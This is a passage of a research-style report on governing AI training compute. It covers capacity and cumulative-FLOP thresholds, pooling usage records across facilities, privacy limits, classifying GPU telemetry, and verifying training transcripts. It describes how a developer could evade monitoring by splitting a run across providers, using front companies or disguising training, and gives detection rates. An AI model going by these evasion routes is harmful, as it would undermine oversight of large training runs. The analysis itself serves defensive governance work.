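| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 54 days | 386 days |
| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | 537 days | 10.6 years |

If both customers are companies from restricted countries, they exceed the export rule's capacity limit on the first day, long before either reaches the EU's limit on accumulated compute. A customer with 700 chips never exceeds the export limit, but after four years it would have used about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would probably have trained several models with that compute, since few developers would train a single model for four years.

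A provider can check a capacity limit when it signs the contract by counting the chips on offer. Measuring accumulated compute requires records for the whole period, and the total changes every day. The capacity limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it is a weaker guide to the models a customer could have trained.

Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both how fast a customer uses compute and how much it has used in total. A customer that rents 5,448 chips for three weeks and then leaves has used only about 40% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. But at that rate it would have passed the threshold within two months, so the provider has a reason to ask whether the training is continuing somewhere else.

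### Adding up records from several facilities

If the training continues elsewhere, nobody sees the total unless the providers combine their records. To do that, they first need a common format. The Open Grid Forum, a standards body for shared scientific computing, published one in the 2000s called the Usage Record. It has fields for the record's identifier, the job, the user's local and global names, the project, the machine, the start and end times and the processor time used. Facilities with different schedulers can convert their logs to this format.

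Europe's research grid, EGI, has long combined records from many computing centers. Software at each center reads the scheduler's log and sends job records or summaries to a central database. EGI also adjusts processor time for speed, so that an hour on a fast processor counts for more than an hour on a slow one. The system was developed for ordinary processors. For AI training, each record would also need the chip model, the number of chips and the utilization, so that the database could convert each job's usage to FLOP.

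According to Alam, the UK's AI supercomputers share a portal that already offers accounting and reporting on demand, and the operators are working on connecting commercial clouds. But Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, while Dawn has about 1,000 Intel ones, so adding their GPU-hours without converting them first gives a total with no clear meaning.

The database also has to match records for the same person across facilities. MyAccessID's persistent identifier could make this possible for users who log in through MyAccessID, but not for company staff whose accounts a facility creates itself.

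A team can divide work among its members and may have several grants, so the database would have to recognize the team as well as each person. NFCS Network+ notes that facilities currently define their groups locally, so the same team could be "mat-llm" at one facility and "leeds-materials" at another. It calls for a single definition across the federation, which would let the database add up a team's work.

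The last step is to group teams by organization, and companies and universities need different treatment. All the projects that one company pays for may well contribute to the same model, so it makes sense to add their compute together. Projects at a large university are usually unrelated. If 50 research groups each used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the university's total would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, even though no group had trained a model with close to that much compute. A better method is to add up compute by project and then by the organizations that pay for the project or receive its results. Facilities could get the names of these organizations from the project record if they adopted the organizational credential described earlier.

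Duplicates can occur when a facility sends the same record twice, or when both the facility and a national portal report the same job. SchedMD says that the SLUID, the code in Ravi's record, is unique across one accounting system and changes whenever Slurm restarts the job. The facility's name and the SLUID together would therefore make a good identifier for the pooled database. A second record with the same identifier would replace the first, while a second run of the job would count separately.

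### A run divided among three providers

Suppose a rule required providers to check any customer that reached 10^25 FLOP, with warnings at 50% and 80% of that threshold, as Heim and Egan recommend. A developer wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It rents 5,448 chips from provider A for about three weeks, saves the partly trained model, and copies it to provider B to continue training. It later moves the model to provider C in the same way.

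| | Compute used | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 40% |
| Provider B | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 40% |
| Provider C | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 40% |
| All three | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 120% |

No provider records enough compute to trigger the first warning. The plan is fairly practical because the developer uses the three sites in sequence and has to move the model only twice. Training at all three sites at once would be harder because connections between data centers are much slower than the network inside one.

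Pooled records would reveal the total if the developer used the same company name or identifier each time. They would not help if it rented from each provider through a different front company and nobody had discovered the common owner. They would also omit work done on the developer's own chips or at providers outside the pool. Few providers can supply enough compute for the largest models, as Heim and colleagues point out, and this offers some protection. It offers less for a run of this size, which a machine like Isambard-AI could complete in about nine weeks.

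Pooling would also flag some innocent customers. A company that trained three separate models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would have the same total, so a provider would have to ask the customer what it was doing, or look at its pattern of use, before concluding that it had broken a rule.

Providers may be reluctant to show each other their customer lists, and competition law may prevent it. Heim and Egan suggest using a cryptographic method called private set intersection for customers approaching the threshold, so that providers could see whether a customer was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. Each provider enters a scrambled list of its customers, and the method reveals only the names that appear on more than one list.

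If providers listed only customers above the 50% warning level, the developer in this example would not appear on any list. A customer that reaches the threshold across three providers must have used at least a third of it at one of them, so a cutoff of one-third would always put that customer on at least one list. That provider could then ask the others for their figures, even if those were below the cutoff. With ten providers, the cutoff would have to be 10% to guarantee the same result. A lower cutoff catches more evasion but also lists more ordinary customers.

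### What pooling reveals about people

Ravi's job records show when he works, which projects he belongs to, and perhaps what he is studying, if he gives his jobs descriptive names. Slurm lets every user see everyone's job records by default, although it has a setting that hides them. A pooled database would combine Ravi's records from all the facilities he uses and could keep them for years.

Under EU and UK data-protection law, job records that replace a user's name with a code generally remain personal data if someone can reasonably trace the code back to that person, and a persistent identifier exists so that services can recognize the same user. The law also restricts using data for purposes unrelated to the original one. Facilities keep job records to run their machines and charge projects. Searching those records for large training runs is a different purpose, so facilities would need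 a legal basis for it. A statute requiring them to pool their records could provide one, but a voluntary arrangement would be harder to justify.

Facilities could reduce the intrusion by sharing only totals above a cutoff. This would keep most researchers out of the database, but it would also miss a developer that stayed below the cutoff at every facility, as in the three-provider example.

The login service could also give each facility a different code for the same person. Two facilities could then not link their records of Ravi by comparing them, and a thief who stole one database could not match it with another. But the pool would also show three unrelated users at 40% of the threshold instead of one at 120%. The login service could translate the codes and add up the usage itself, reporting only the people above the threshold. It would then learn how much computing everyone does, which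 it currently has no need to know, and become a more attractive target for attackers.

Monthly totals would hide people's working hours and the names of their jobs, but they would also hide how many chips a customer held at once. A customer that used 5,448 chips for 4 days has almost the same total as one that used 726 chips for 30 days, though only the first exceeds the export rule's 758-chip limit. Including the largest number of chips held at once in each monthly report would fix this with little loss of privacy.

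The most sensible compromise for research facilities is probably to pool monthly totals for each project and the organizations behind it, along with that peak number of chips. Names and individual job records would stay at the facility, which could release them if an unusual total led to a lawful request. These totals would be enough to identify a company that spread a training run over several facilities under its own name. They would miss someone like Ravi if he secretly trained parts of one model under a materials project at one facility and a protein project at another, because only a record of his own use across facilities would connect the two.

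## What usage records show about what was trained and why

Ravi's job record shows that he held 1,024 chips for a day, and the facility can estimate how many FLOP they performed. To compare the job with Maya's application, its staff would also want to know whether he was training a model, which one, what data he used and what the team wanted the model for. The measurements a facility can take depend heavily on the kind of calculation a chip is doing, much less on which model it is training, and hardly at all on what the training data is about.

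| Question | Most useful record | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was it AI work? | Chip counters, especially the number format | Strong for ordinary jobs |
| Was it training? | Power, memory and network measurements over time | Strong for ordinary jobs, weaker if the user disguises the work |
| How large was it? | Scheduler log and chip utilization | Good, though an assumed utilization can be wrong by a factor of two |
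| Which model was it? | Total compute and the size of saved files | Weak, because many models fit the same figures |
| What data went into it? | Amount of data stored or transferred | Very weak, because the amount does not reveal the content |
| What was it for? | Project description | The applicant's own word |

### How training differs from other work

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job is running from measurements taken outside the program. Heim and colleagues list measurements that compute providers could use. A provider can look at the number format to separate AI work from scientific simulation. Simulations of weather or fluids often use 64-bit numbers because rounding errors build up over many steps, whereas AI training usually works well with 16 or even 8 bits. Chips can count their operations in each format, but monitoring a single customer in this much detail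 is unusual, so a provider would have to explain it in its terms of service. The format is good evidence of the kind of job but not proof, because some simulations also use short numbers.

Inference (running a finished model) uses much the same number formats as training, so the provider has to look at how the job behaves over time to tell them apart.

Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the program calculates how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) contributed to the errors. In the optimizer update, the program changes the parameters slightly. A finished model needs only the forward pass to answer questions.

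The extra steps affect several measurements. The forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, while the optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the power draw drops briefly. Training also takes more memory, because the program must store the corrections as well as the parameters. Chips that share a training job exchange results in every cycle, which produces regular bursts of traffic between them but little traffic with the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, exchanges messages with users all day, and its chips are busier at some hours than at others.

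A provider may be able to identify the largest jobs from the customer's order alone, without any of these measurements. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who orders tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network probably intends to train a large model. For a closer look, they suggest that the provider first run known jobs on each kind of cluster it rents out and record the measurements. It could then set simple thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns from these examples to sort new jobs. The provider could compare the classifier's results with customers' declarations and follow up when they differed or a result was uncertain.

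Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues, in interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, that the industry often collects such measurements already to make its services run better. But Heim and colleagues doubted that published classifiers would be as accurate in a commercial cloud. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and the patterns change as developers adopt new methods. Even an error rate of 5% could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

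### Experiments with real jobs

In an early public test at an MIT supercomputing center, Tang, Chen and colleagues ran and labeled 3,430 jobs covering 26 neural-network designs (*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, 2022). A classifier had to identify each job's design from 60 seconds of readings from seven GPU sensors, which covered measures such as power draw, temperature and memory use. In the main comparison, the best method was right 93% of the time on samples from the middle of a job. On samples from the start, the best result was 83%, possibly because most jobs begin by loading data.

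All the labeled jobs were training runs, so the experiment did not test whether a classifier could separate training from inference. The networks were also small by today's standards, and the classifier was trained on examples of every design used to test it. Jobs on a real machine would include designs missing from its training data.

Two experiments from 2026 used current language models. In one of them, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine standard readings once a second on nine Nvidia GPU models. They made 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Some training runs involved models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. When they left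 one GPU model out of the classifier's examples and then tested it on that model, accuracy was at least 99.4%.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power use of a single Nvidia H200 from outside the computer by clamping a probe around its power cables. They took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 recordings of ordinary work covered 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training.

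Neither experiment used more than eight chips at once, whereas Ravi's job used 1,024. A larger job may well be easier to recognize, because traffic between chips provides another clue. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training they spread over several chips. But a test on eight chips cannot show how well the method works on a machine with thousands of chips, failing computers and other users' traffic.

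Even a small error rate would produce many false alarms on such a machine. The classifier mistook about 3% of the non-training samples for training. Suppose a facility runs 10,000 non-training jobs and 100 training jobs a month. If the same error rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would flag about 300 of the non-training jobs and 99 of the training jobs, so about three out of four alarms would be false. The facility could avoid most of the work of reviewing them by checking only jobs that use several hundred chips or more. There would be few jobs that large, so staff could review each alarm by hand.

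Both 2026 experiments included users who tried to disguise training as other work. The classifiers recognized most of these attempts, especially after being trained on similar ones, but some kinds often went undetected. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test, the user knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, and the improved version caught between 43% and 87% of such attempts that it had not seen before. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise slowed training by between 28% and 69% compared with ordinary training of the same model. A developer that needs thousands of chips for months might find this too expensive, but someone with a small job might not mind.

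The classifiers also depend on genuine readings. At a shared facility, the operator normally controls the monitoring software, so an ordinary user cannot easily falsify its readings. But some clouds rent out "bare-metal" machines, on which the customer controls all the software, and Heim and colleagues note that chip measurements are harder to collect there. A developer that owns its machines could send a regulator readings from an earlier, permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would avoid this problem, but an inspector would have to install it and make sure nobody tampered with it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores how to infer a chip's activity from timing and memory tests when neither the chip nor the computer around it can be trusted.

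*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become less useful. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt problems and updating them according to the results. Much of the computation in such a job is inference, but the job still produces a changed model. Finished models can also use large amounts of compute on a hard question, so a government might care about a job that a classifier correctly labeled as inference.

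### Why compute does not identify a model

Suppose the facility has established that Maya's project trained a language model and used 10^24 FLOP to do it. For a standard language model, the compute in a training run is approximately:

**FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more.

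Many combinations of parameters and tokens give the same total:

| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, less data | 70 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Small model, more data | 7 billion | 24 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Model with 200 billion parameters that uses a tenth of them at a time | 20 billion | 8.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |

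These would be very different models. At 16 bits per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one H100, so it would be cheap to copy and run. The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes and needs at least two. The model in the last row has a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only part of the network. Someone who knew its total parameter count but not its design would overestimate its training compute by a factor of ten.

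The project might instead have trained ten models with 10^23 FLOP each. The scheduler log can help distinguish the two, because successive jobs in one long run tend to have similar names and chip counts. But Ravi chooses the names, and ten similar experiments in a row could look much the same.

Storage records can narrow the choice further. If the team regularly saves files of about 140 gigabytes, the larger model is more likely than the smaller one. But the facility would have to know what was in the files to be sure, because they could also contain the data needed to resume training, which takes up several times as much space as the parameters. Memory use is less helpful for a job of this size, because Ravi's 1,024 chips have about 82 terabytes of memory in total if each has 80 gigabytes, which is enough for any model in the table.

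If a team publishes its model, the facility can check the published description against its logs. For example, a team that claims to have trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens should have used about 10^24 FLOP. If the logs show a tenth of that, the team either did most of the training elsewhere or started from an existing model. This check can expose a false description, but a match doesn't prove that the description is true, because training a different model could have used the same amount of compute.

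### What the records reveal about data

Training data has to be moved onto the cluster. At about four bytes of text per token, 2.4 trillion tokens would take up roughly 10 terabytes and 24 trillion almost 100. Heim and colleagues note that providers already meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes bill for it, so a facility could get some idea of how much text the team had brought in.

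An estimate of training data size based on network traffic would be rough, because a team can compress its data, train on it several times, or use data already on the machine. More importantly, it would show only the amount of data, since ten terabytes of chemistry papers look the same on a network meter as ten terabytes of novels.

To learn more, someone has to look at the files. A commercial provider generally promises not to open them without the customer's permission, except to keep the machines working or comply with the law. At a public facility, administrators can often open files on the shared storage unless users have encrypted them. They might find a folder of chemistry papers, but this would not prove that Ravi had trained a model on it. Reading users' files is also far more intrusive than reading job records, and researchers who work with medical or commercial data might refuse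 to use a facility that did it routinely.

### Why purpose is out of reach

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, argues that there is no easily observable difference between training a model for social benefit and training one for crime. Both need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data, and sometimes even the data is the same. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous could help a drug company avoid them or a weapons program find them. Both could run identical jobs on identical data, so even complete access to a job would not reveal its purpose.

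The purpose can also change after training. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model by training it a little more on new data, and it needs very little compute. Suppose someone fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 1/24,000 of the compute in the original run. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would finish it in less than two hours. The job would be far below any threshold for large training runs, and the person who ran it might never have been a customer of the facility that trained the original model. Shavit accepts that his proposal for monitoring large runs would not cover fine-tuning or other small-scale training. He also notes that a finished model can run on consumer hardware.

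The main remaining evidence of purpose is the project description, which the applicant wrote before the work began. Reviewers may have checked whether the plan made scientific sense, but an applicant with something to hide would make sure that it did.

### Comparing the description with the records

The description is still useful because it usually contains claims about the work that a facility can check. Suppose Maya had written that her team would train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of text about materials. By the 6 × parameters × tokens formula, this would take about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or less than two and a half days on Ravi's 1,024 chips. If the logs showed 10^24 FLOP, the project would have used about 12 times as much as the plan required. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total use can be two to four times that of the final run, which would not explain the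 difference, so the facility would have good reason to ask about it. A reviewer could also compare the plan with the number of GPU-hours requested before the award.

Comparing usage records with the application can also expose a false description of the type of work. If an applicant asks for time to simulate batteries but the chips' activity looks like language-model training for weeks, the description is probably wrong or out of date. The same is true if a project described as fine-tuning an existing model on a few chips holds a thousand of them for a month.

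Neither case proves dishonesty. Researchers change their plans when an experiment fails or someone publishes a better method, and battery researchers may find that a neural network can replace part of their simulation. Staff should first ask the principal investigator for an explanation. An updated description would make later comparisons more reliable.

The comparison works much less well when the false claim is about the subject. If Ravi misused his protein account to train Maya's model, the facility would already expect to see training on that project. Protein models can have much the same design as language models, so the measurements might look ordinary. The facility would probably notice only if the job was much larger than the protein team had planned. If he kept to the right project but added texts on another subject to the training data, no usage record would show it.

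A facility can use usage records to check whether a project is doing roughly the kind and amount of work it described. A match only weakly supports the stated purpose, because the same records would fit many other purposes equally well.

### Checking a run with the developer's help

To learn which model a developer trained and on what data, a checker needs evidence that only the developer can supply. One kind is a checkpoint, the saved state of a model partway through training. Another is a commitment, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. A developer that gives the facility a commitment to its data before training can keep the data secret but cannot later substitute a different dataset without the facility noticing.

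A commitment to a dataset does not show that the developer used the data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that records which documents the program used at each step, along with a commitment to the updated model. An auditor can confirm that nobody has changed the ledger since it was written, but not that the training happened as recorded, because a developer could write false entries from the start.

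Shavit proposed a way to check the training itself. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters in their memory. The developer would keep a training transcript of the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. An inspector would take the snapshots from a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the transcript of the training that produced each one. The inspector would then re-run parts of that training to check whether it led to the snapshot. Governments would also track chip sales, so that a developer could not train on hardware the inspector didn't know about.

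Inspectors can check a fairly small random sample of chips. If a developer used 1% of its chips for an undeclared run and each of them saved a snapshot, an inspector who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used in the run. But the plan needs chips with secure logging software, and when Shavit wrote, developers already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of logging on the chip as medium and estimates that it would take one to five years.

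Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how to check a transcript without repeating the whole run. If governments repeated every run in full, they would need as much compute as all the developers together. Their method combines several checks:

- The checker re-runs a few segments of the training, each from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results. They will not match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences, so the checker has to allow some tolerance.
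- For the other segments, the checker uses the fact that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. If the developer really trained on a batch of text between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict that text better than similar text it has never seen. A small sample is enough for this test.
- The developer fixes the random numbers that determine the model's starting state and the order of the data before training. This makes it much harder to invent a false history that leads to the same finished model.

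In experiments on models with up to about a billion parameters, the checks added as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. If that figure held for the largest Apertus model, which is much bigger, the checks would take about 78,000 GPU-hours.

Choi and colleagues do not claim that their method is secure against every attack, and they say an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the true one by only a few items. This matters for dangerous subjects, where a small amount of specialized text could be more important than billions of ordinary web pages. The checker also receives the model, data and code, so the developer has to trust it to keep them secret.

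### Newer methods and what they cost

Work since 2025 has tried to reduce either the need for trust or the cost. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends partial re-running to other declared jobs. It stresses that re-running a segment proves little unless the rules also prevent a developer from presenting pieces of different training runs as one run. Scher and Thiergart suggest sending the full transcript to a data center that both sides trust, where they think partial re-running could verify practically any property of a training run, including the model's design, settings and data. Rival governments might take years to agree on such a data center. A university and a public facility would find it much easier, because the university already runs its code and stores its data at the facility.

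*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to fine-tuning, a method that would not require anyone to see the data. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing the information that went into it. The paper also discusses related protocols that certify general properties of a dataset without showing any examples from it.

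These proofs are still too slow for large models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that one system needed just under a second per update of a 10-million-parameter model. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a single update of a 70-billion-parameter model would take up to about two hours, and a large training run has many thousands of updates. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a different way to verify outsourced training, describes current proof systems as resource-intensive and hard to deploy for routine training of large models.

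Liu and Sharma's own method is faster. While the model trains, their software records a short fingerprint of the model and the data at every step, and signs the records in a chain so that changing one breaks the rest. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the training followed the declared procedure. Anyone with the finished record can check whether the run included a particular piece of text. Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, training took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory.

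For a run like Apertus, the developer would have to pay for more than a million extra GPU-hours at 19% overhead. The guarantee also assumes that the developer cannot forge or copy the software that signs the records. Liu and Sharma designed the system mainly to help researchers trust each other's published results, and the assumption is more reasonable for that use than for a government that controls its own machines and has skilled hackers. A shared facility could strengthen the guarantee by running the signing software on a computer that its users do not control.

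The method can be used to check for specific texts. A checker with a list of forbidden documents could look for each one, but could not search more generally for anything useful for making weapons. The checker might also miss documents that someone had reworded.

Hardware that hides a job from the provider, such as Nvidia's H100 in its protected mode, can also issue a signed statement about the job. According to Heim and colleagues, a developer might one day use such statements to prove that it had trained on a certain dataset or run a certain safety test. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested these uses in commercial operation.

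The methods ask different things of the developer:

| Method | Cooperation needed | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots on chips | Chips with secure logging, a transcript of every run and access for inspectors | No measured figure |
| Transcript with partial re-running | Data, code and checkpoints, and a random order fixed in advance | As little as 1.3% of the training compute |
| Signed record of every step | Special software from the first step onward | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory in a test with 2 billion parameters |
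| Zero-knowledge proof | A special proof system | Almost a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters |
| Inspection | Access to the code, the data, the finished model and the team | Mainly experts' time |

Inspection is the least technical method and probably the most useful for judging purpose. An expert who reads the code, looks through the data and talks to Maya and Ravi separately might notice that their explanations do not fit the work. The expert could also test the finished model. If a model for materials science turned out to be very good at planning cyberattacks, that would matter to the facility whatever the team had intended. An inspection can only cover what exists at the time, so it cannot establish what a later owner will do with the model.

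### What a facility could reasonably require

A facility could require the stronger evidence only for the few projects that train very large models or work on sensitive subjects such as biology. Before training, the team would deposit commitments to its code, its data and the random order of that data. During the run, it would save checkpoints regularly and keep them for an agreed period. If a serious question arose later, the facility could re-run a few segments on the same machine, which would avoid many of the differences that another type of chip would introduce.

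Storing the checkpoints would be a noticeable cost. A checkpoint from which a 70-billion-parameter model can resume training takes up nearly a terabyte, so 100 of them would need about 100 terabytes. Teams already save checkpoints, but they often delete older ones to free up space.

The facility would also have to write these duties into the terms of the award. A team that never fixed its random order or has deleted its checkpoints cannot recreate the evidence when an investigator asks for it two years later.
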